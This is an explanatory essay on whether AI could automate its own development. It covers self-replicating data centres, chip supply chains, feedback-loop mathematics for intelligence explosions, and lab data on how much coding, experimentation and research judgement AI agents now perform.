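# AI that builds its own successors and data centres: how the loop would work and how fast it could run

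## The proposal, and what it takes to make an AI model

A self-replicating data centre would be one whose AI systems use robots to build more data centres, along with the chips and power plants those centres need. It is the physical half of a larger proposal, that AI could take over all the work of producing AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, raised the idea of self-replicating data centres in October 2026 with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in the podcast episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). "People talk a lot about RSI as an AI that does AI research," Altman said, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026), but there is "relatively little talk about self-replicating data centers". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do the next round of improving.

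Altman envisions AI controlling robots that run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build data centres. The purpose is "a lot of really cheap compute", meaning computing power. OpenAI already has its own chip and is learning to build its own data centres, and Constantin reports that it will now direct its robotics programme towards building them. Altman called the goal "within grasp". When Collison asked whether permits and parts delay construction more than labour does, Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, which would end the shortage "over a long period of time".

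Altman made the argument before the interview, in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that if people have to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots can then operate the entire supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and running factories, they can build more robots, and the larger workforce can build more chip factories and data centres. The argument depends heavily on robots being able to do all this, which the essay does not try to show. Later that year Altman told a technology fair in Dubai that data centres able to build other data centres "aren't that far off", according to Dayanand's *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres*.

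The essay also predicts that as data-centre production becomes automatic, the cost of intelligence will fall to near the cost of electricity. A rough calculation shows how large that fall would be. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the typical capital cost of a gigawatt (a billion watts) of server power at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Spread over five years, the hardware alone costs $6 billion a year. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $530 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Even with a generous margin for cooling, the hardware costs several times as much as the power. Robots that only put up buildings would leave most of the total cost unchanged, so Altman's prediction requires chip production to be automated too.

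In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Altman's proposal extends this idea from designing the machines to making them. "Intelligence supply chain" is an informal name for everything this involves: research, data, training, chips, power, buildings and their upkeep. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman named several parts of this chain (electricity, power equipment, chip-factory capacity, racks and consumer demand) and agreed that they have to grow together because there is no time to build them one after another.

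### From minerals to a running data centre

An AI chip begins as silicon. Refiners purify it, and wafer makers grow it in furnaces, then slice and polish it into wafers, thin discs usually 300 millimetres across. Six companies, among them Shin-Etsu Handotai, SUMCO and GlobalWafers, make most of the world's wafers, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI chip supply chain*. Other firms supply the specialised chemicals and gases, and mining companies supply the raw materials for all of them. Material flows through these stages continuously, so there is no single figure for how long they take.

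Designing the chip takes a year or longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the steps. Engineers set the chip's requirements, turn them into a detailed model of the circuit's logic, and use design software to translate the model into a physical layout. They simulate the design and check it for errors before sending it to a factory, because a mistake in the manufactured chip is expensive. Nvidia and AMD design chips to sell. According to Epoch AI, Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, with help from partners such as Broadcom for Google and Marvell for Amazon.

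A chip factory, or fab, then prints the layout onto the wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away whatever the developed coating leaves bare. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced fabrication. The process is already almost fully automatic, with tools carrying the wafers from step to step and inspecting them for defects. IAPS adds that human engineers and technicians still oversee the process, maintain the equipment and look for gains in efficiency. So the fab work left for AI and robots to take over is mostly supervision, repair and improvement.

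The wafers usually go to another plant, which cuts them into separate chips, tests them and packages the good ones. For AI chips, packaging includes joining the processor to stacks of very fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Making a chip in existing factories therefore takes roughly four months, but expanding the supply takes much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) puts a major fab upgrade at about two years, partly because the necessary machines, largely from the Dutch firm ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits.

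Manufacturers mount the packaged chips in servers and the servers in racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips. A company that orders tens of thousands of chips waits about six months for them.

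The building exists to bring in electricity and get rid of heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which will need as much electricity as Seattle and cost $32 billion, including equipment. The developer, Crusoe, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after breaking ground, and about 3,000 workers were on site in July 2025. After the roof is finished, crews typically need about 150 days to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network, according to the rule of thumb Epoch AI uses to estimate opening dates from satellite pictures.

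Estimates of the total time to build a data centre vary because they use different end points. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for gigawatt-scale sites. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that the building shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. A developer that installs its own gas turbines, as at Abilene, can switch on the site before the full grid connection is ready.

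The best-known makers of AI models, OpenAI and Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), own very little of this equipment and mostly rent it. Anthropic's suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and three of the four are also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic has begun to set up its own data centres, but its partners will find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute. A lab that automated all of its employees' work would still depend on other companies for nearly everything physical.

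### From research to a released model

The remaining stages are digital, and the labs do them in-house with a good deal of help from AI. Researchers look for better training methods and try them at small scale, since a full-sized trial is expensive. Engineers assemble the data, which includes text, images, code and synthetic data generated by existing models. In the training run, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. A further phase, post-training, turns the result into a useful assistant or agent. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that a leading model takes about three months to train. Post-training takes much less time. Lab staff and outside evaluators then test the model, and the lab deploys it by running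 copies in data centres for users.

Compute has three uses in this part of the process. Training is the run that produces the model. Experiments are the trials that come before training, along with unsuccessful runs. Inference is running finished models.

The final training run gets most of the public attention but only a small part of the research money. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about 10 per cent of it on the final runs of released models. The figure was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese labs whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. Training's share of the actual calculation is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big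 training run does.

The share of compute that goes to inference varies by company and year. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers. The distinction between research and inference becomes less clear once AI does research, because running a finished model as a researcher is itself inference. It also uses compute that could have gone to experiments.

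Counting chips also leaves out the quality of the algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the calculation, a lab gains as much as if it had doubled its chips. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A lab with ten times the chips and algorithms ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Forethought estimated that effective compute for training had recently been doubling about every three months. At that rate it grows by a factor of 16 in a year, a little over one order of magnitude.

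### Where the three loops close

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up AI development. Each loop closes when an improvement starts helping to produce the next one, and the delay before this happens is the loop's time lag.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which yields better AI on the same chips. The loop closes when a lab uses these improvements to train or fine-tune a successor, meaning the next model, which the present one has wholly or partly designed or trained. Until then, a better algorithm doesn't help the next round of research. The lag is about three months for a new model and shorter for post-training. This loop requires no physical construction, only automating the work of the labs' own researchers and engineers.

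The chip-technology loop runs through the research departments of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, where AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. The same number of factories then produces chips with more computing power. The loop closes when fabs have adopted the new technology and made enough new chips for data centres to run AI on them, which takes many months. AI might shorten the year or more that design takes, but making the chips would still take four months until someone changed the manufacturing process too.

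Altman says people neglect the production loop, where AI and robots make more chips, power plants and data centres, which run more AI and robots. Forethought's central case is robots that do the mining and build and operate chip factories. Altman's version adds turbines, solar panels and data centres. The loop closes only when chips from a new factory are running in a powered data centre, so the lag is years long.

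People already drive progress along all three routes, and OpenAI's recent growth illustrates two of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing power grew about 17-fold. More equipment and electricity account for a factor of nine or ten. The rest, a little under a factor of two, came from chips that do more computation per watt. Better algorithms brought further gains and needed no extra power.

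Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first, because it is entirely virtual and the labs can watch their own staff do it. It expects chip production to come last, because that requires advanced robotics across a very wide range of physical tasks. In the four to five years that a new fab currently takes, a lab training one model every three months could complete the software loop 16 or more times.

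## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Whether progress accelerates depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Each round may add less than the one before, so repeating the loop many times does not guarantee acceleration. People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for several different things, which tends to obscure this question.

### Four ideas that people confuse

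*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates four ideas. A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. Most technologies have such loops. Machine tools, for example, help make better machine tools. AI has long had them too, so finding another is weak evidence of an acceleration.

AI research becomes automatable when AI, working on its own, can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Labs might still employ people to do research that is automatable in this sense, because of regulation or slow adoption.

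Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI systems can keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. A lab whose progress accelerates only because investors buy it more chips every year does not meet this condition.

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion most strictly, as AI capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. Most writers use the phrase more loosely. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines it as a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that ends in AI well beyond human ability.

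Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable. This definition is about who does the work, so meeting it would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. A fully automated lab could take longer over each successor than over the last. Nor does acceleration require full automation, since a lab where people still choose the projects could speed up if the help they got from AI grew fast enough. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the term far more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applying it even where people still do almost all the work. Two people can therefore agree on everything AI does in the labs and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement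 has begun.

### The missing step in Good's argument

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasons that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

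The conclusion doesn't follow. Ord points out that Good takes it for granted that the process repeats, with the first machine designing a second and the second designing a third. Even if it does repeat, each improvement may be smaller than the last. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

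Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show when progress speeds up and when it fades. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If each doubling instead requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first takes 2 months, the second 1.5 and the third a little over 1, so progress speeds up.

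Ideas become harder to find in both versions. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed less than doubles, and slows down if it more than doubles. Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that the ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, similarly recast the argument as a question about the returns on reinvesting intellectual work. Measurement is needed to establish the missing premise, because it doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

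### How strong a loop has to be

The usual measure of this is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model of the software loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI discovers improvements faster, and those improvements make the algorithms better still. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a low one weakens the whole loop, and if any of them is zero there is no feedback.

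A second, shorter loop runs directly from existing algorithms to the pace of discovery. Past discoveries speed up research by providing tools and ideas to build on, but they also slow it down because researchers have already found the easy ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists put the elasticity of this direct loop well below 1, which is why steady progress there has required more and more research effort. The strengths of separate loops add, so if the direct loop has a strength of 0.2, adding the longer loop's 0.6 gives a total elasticity of 0.8.

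The threshold is a total of 1. Growth rates are percentages, so if the stock of algorithms rises by 1 per cent and the pace of discovery rises by less than 1 per cent, the growth rate falls. There are three possibilities:

- Below 1, growth slows in percentage terms and the loop fades. Progress doesn't stop. At a total of 0.5, for example, it grows with the square of time.
- At exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time.
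- Above 1, the growth rate itself rises, and the acceleration sustains itself for as long as the total stays there.

Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calibration puts the software loop below the threshold for now, though getting stronger.

Other loops run through money and equipment. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next AI more capable. The formula for these loops is longer because chips and data accumulate separately from algorithms, but the contributions of the loops still add together. Several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration could therefore sustain one together. Even if the software loop would fade by itself, the chip-technology and production loops might make up the shortfall, which is the formal reason for considering the whole intelligence supply chain at once.

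### An illustration with doubling times

Small differences in total elasticity eventually have large effects. If total elasticity, E, stays constant, each doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. The table assumes an initial doubling time of six months and shows how much capability has multiplied after one, two and three years. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

| Total elasticity (E) | First three doublings (months) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
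|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 7.4, 9.1 | 3.5× | 9× | 18× |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 4× | 16× | 64× |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.2, 4.5 | 4.5× | 38× | about 1,800× |

After one year the three cases are close together, and a lab with rough measures of capability would struggle to tell which one it was in. After three years the highest is a hundred times the lowest. Speed alone is also a poor guide. Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences shows this in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), using a related model that compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder further progress becomes. In the simplest version, extra compute or staff makes progress faster without changing that balance. So a lab can advance quickly even while its loop is fading, and progress can look ordinary at first in a loop that has passed the threshold.

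In the bottom row, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. The doubling times therefore add up to about 46 months, by which point the formula gives infinite capability, which is impossible. The formula becomes doubtful much earlier. After 23 months a doubling takes three months, about as long as it now takes to train a leading model, and after 45 months it takes less than six days.

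Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. He says the formula gives that result because it assumes each improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. Real loops have a time lag, which Ord calls the generation time. If the lag cannot fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up while the lag fell from human speed towards machine speed, then continue as a very fast exponential, and finally flatten out as it approached some limit. He thinks even a fading or steady loop could be dangerous. A single tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

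Much of the debate uses a different number, the returns parameter r. Eth and Davidson define it as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research behind it doubles. If r is 0.7, one doubling of software takes about 1.43 doublings of cumulative research, so each software doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last. Twice as much AI labour is available to do it, so it takes 2.7 ÷ 2, or 1.35, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. In the toy model of papers, r is about 0.6 in the fading case and about 1.7 in the accelerating case.

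Both r and E equal 1 at the threshold, but they differ everywhere else. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and researchers working in parallel don't get in each other's way, E equals 2 − 1/r. An r of 1.2 then corresponds to an E of about 1.17, and doublings that start at six months add up to 55 months, compared with 46 for an E of 1.2. Ord's paper uses the letter r for E. Software can still improve quickly for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, it would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing substantially.

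### Bottlenecks and the record of science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that the history of science is evidence against an intelligence explosion. He says scientific progress is linear, even though past results help current research and the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. He expects a self-improving AI to stagnate in the same way.

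This is good evidence that the direct loop, from existing knowledge to new knowledge, is weak. It is much weaker evidence about the loop through AI capability, because science has had nothing quite like it. Discoveries have given scientists better instruments, but not better brains or the ability to make copies of their best colleagues. The total could therefore exceed 1 even if Chollet is right about the direct loop.

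Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess, where the usual Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year improves linearly by its rating but exponentially by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. An objection from the philosopher David Thorstad has the same problem. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument, he cites a finding that exponential improvements in hardware produce only linear gains. The loop depends on how much a gain speeds up the next round of research, and the choice of scale doesn't change that, because a scale that makes the link from algorithms to capability look weaker makes the link from capability to research look stronger by the same factor.

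Chollet has also argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and its tools, which already form a self-improving system. Such systems tend to improve linearly or along an S-curve, as Crivello summarises the point in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. But Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population and economic growth sped up substantially over the past million years, with the growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which in turn fed more people. This loop later broke, and the acceleration ended, as people in richer countries began having fewer children.

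Chollet's best argument, made in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, is that recursive self-improvement is real but typically not explosive, because no system exists in isolation and improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. The mathematics allows for this, since elasticities need not stay constant. Suppose that training consists of two steps, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only the second. Cutting that step's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45 per cent. Cutting it to a tenth again saves only another 8 per cent of what remains, and no improvement to the second step can save more than half the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop passes the threshold for a while and then drops back below it. A spurt can also end because there is little left to gain. If software already uses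 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, its speed on that chip can at most double.

Human judgement may be another bottleneck. Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most and that people still do it better. It replies that breakthroughs are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. Even if AI never learns to choose problems well, Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration", because each researcher can direct far more work. The first point is persuasive about speed, but the second claims too much. If people still have to do one hour of work in every twenty, the whole job can get at most twenty times faster, even if AI does the other nineteen hours instantly. Progress can keep accelerating past that point only if the human share keeps shrinking.

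The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow much faster. But in a long-running debate with Yudkowsky, he doubts that one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. He argues that progress comes from many small, interdependent innovations spread across firms and specialisms, so a lab that improved only its own part would soon have to wait for the rest.

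Software research is unusually concentrated, with a leading lab doing most of the software loop's work in-house, so Hanson's point applies more to chips and power plants, where a lab depends on many other companies. But Burtsev's model suggests that dispersed progress can also accelerate. Labs reuse each other's software, read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so an improvement at one can speed up research at another, and the first can then use the improved version. With enough of this exchange, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold even if no lab would on its own.

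## How much of AI research AI systems now do

In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose the research questions and decide which results to act on. AI's share of the work differs greatly from task to task, and the software loop gets stronger as that share grows.

Labs mainly use AI for research through agents, which carry out a task over many steps by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, breaks down the output of the company's research agents by type of work, from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the findings. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have since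 grown noticeably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), Google uses AI just as widely, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, though more in some areas than in others.

By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The value of their agent use at list prices was recently doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Both figures measure inputs to research. An agent can run for eight hours and achieve nothing, and the list-price value rises whenever researchers switch to a more expensive model.

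### Writing code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The true share is probably a little higher, because the system that credits lines to Claude misses some, and automatic tools produce some of the rest. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

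Engineers now spend more of their time setting goals and reviewing what Claude produces. Review has become a bottleneck, so Claude also checks each proposed change. When Anthropic ran this check on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The check is useful, but it is far from able to replace human review.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has modelled why eight times the code need not mean eight times the research, though others at METR disagree with the model.

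Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day on code and half on other work, and every project needs both in the same proportions. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. If code output rises eightfold, much of the extra code must be code that wasn't worth writing before.

In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so counting it as four years of research would overstate how much time AI saved.

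The share of code also doesn't measure how much help the agent had. A line counts as Claude's even if an engineer had to correct Claude several times to get it right. At OpenAI, in the six months before its September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Running and watching training

OpenAI's November figures cover tasks that agents finished without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

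| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From the start of August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. An agent can therefore write most of a lab's code and still fail at most of the harder coding jobs without help.

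Agents have also taken over a good deal of troubleshooting. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them.

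People are still needed to fix the hardest faults. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. People at OpenAI also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI warns that its success rates don't isolate changes in the agents' ability, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. If researchers hand over more of the jobs they've learned agents do well, the rate rises even if the agents stay the same. If they hand over harder jobs, the rate understates how much the agents have improved. For its September figures, OpenAI also used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If more of those tasks were failures than successes, the true rates were lower.

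### Designing experiments

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while the code still passes fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

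This test compares models better than a count of code does, because the task stays the same. The figure of 52 matters less, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training, and engineers have already tuned the code for a lab's largest runs. People choose the goal and the measure of success, so the test covers only the search for a better way to reach a known target.

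A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 left more of the work to the agents. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers defined a floor, the weak supervisor's result alone, and a ceiling, the strong model's result when trained on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap between the two that it recovered. If the floor were 60 per cent accuracy and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap.

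Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent by proposing hypotheses, designing and running every experiment themselves, and sharing their findings with one another. They ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. Two people working ordinary hours for a week would put in about 80 hours, so the agents had around ten times as long. A lab that can run many agents at once can reasonably use them this way, but the comparison doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher hour for hour.

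The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could make repeated attempts at a fixed target. A long search like this can find methods that suit the particular test and work less well elsewhere. The project is good evidence that agents can design experiments when they have a score to measure their progress, but people still had to decide whether the score measured the right thing.

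Chan and colleagues report that an automated research system came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a complete paper, which passed peer review at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They call this an early proof of concept.

### Choosing questions and judging results

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose good problems, trust the right results and abandon dead ends. Anthropic says Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals, but it has found signs that Claude is improving at smaller decisions.

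Anthropic tested whether its models could choose a better next step than researchers, using real sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

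Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong, so a model had a good chance of winning just by suggesting something different. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If that rate also holds for Mythos Preview, the model would beat researchers across a whole session only if they went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent shows that models are improving at these choices, but the second test makes it unlikely that they have overtaken the researchers.

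METR tested judgement on a larger scale in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new tests of what AI systems can do. METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One explanation for the gap suggests that it could last. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.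 Anthropic also accepts that more compute and data may never produce the judgement of a great researcher. In that case, progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all the leading models.

Anthropic also offers a less conservative reading of its evidence, in which research taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Models once could not explain why a joke is funny or work out what another person believes, and later learned to do both. Chan and colleagues say that in some situations AI systems can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

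Much depends on whether models can get enough feedback to improve their judgement. A bad debugging decision usually shows up within hours, while a badly chosen research programme can take a year to fail. But labs have records of many past experiments and their results. A computer can mark a model's predictions of those results, so labs could use them to train judgement without waiting for new projects to finish. Nobody knows whether a model trained this way would also choose well among untried questions.

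So far, the evidence of improvement concerns decisions within a project. METR's result is discouraging about how well AI systems choose projects. High-level planning also makes up little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Deciding what to work on takes far fewer words than writing the code, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it.

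### Estimates for the whole job

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new, harder set of tasks, and they estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

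A horizon of 27 hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, or more than three working days. It doesn't mean that AI can do any three days of a researcher's work, because the test tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours, though someone who already knew the project might finish it sooner.

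Estimates for long tasks have also been very uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks METR has added since then have somewhat reduced this uncertainty. The broad trend is well supported, but small differences between the latest models mean little.

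Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Claude "leads" work when it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. This measures AI's part in research better than its share of code does, because code that needed constant direction from an engineer doesn't count.

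The estimate's weakness is that it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model can have the same blind spots as the model it rates, and so accept its plausible mistakes. It may also be unable to tell from the record of a task whether the result later proved useful. AI's share of the work can also rise while people's workload stays the same, because AI adds tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent is too big to dismiss, but it would be more convincing if outside researchers had checked a sample of the ratings by hand.

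People's own estimates of how much AI helps them have different problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Staff have to imagine how the same work would have gone without AI, and earlier METR research found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, criticising the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions.

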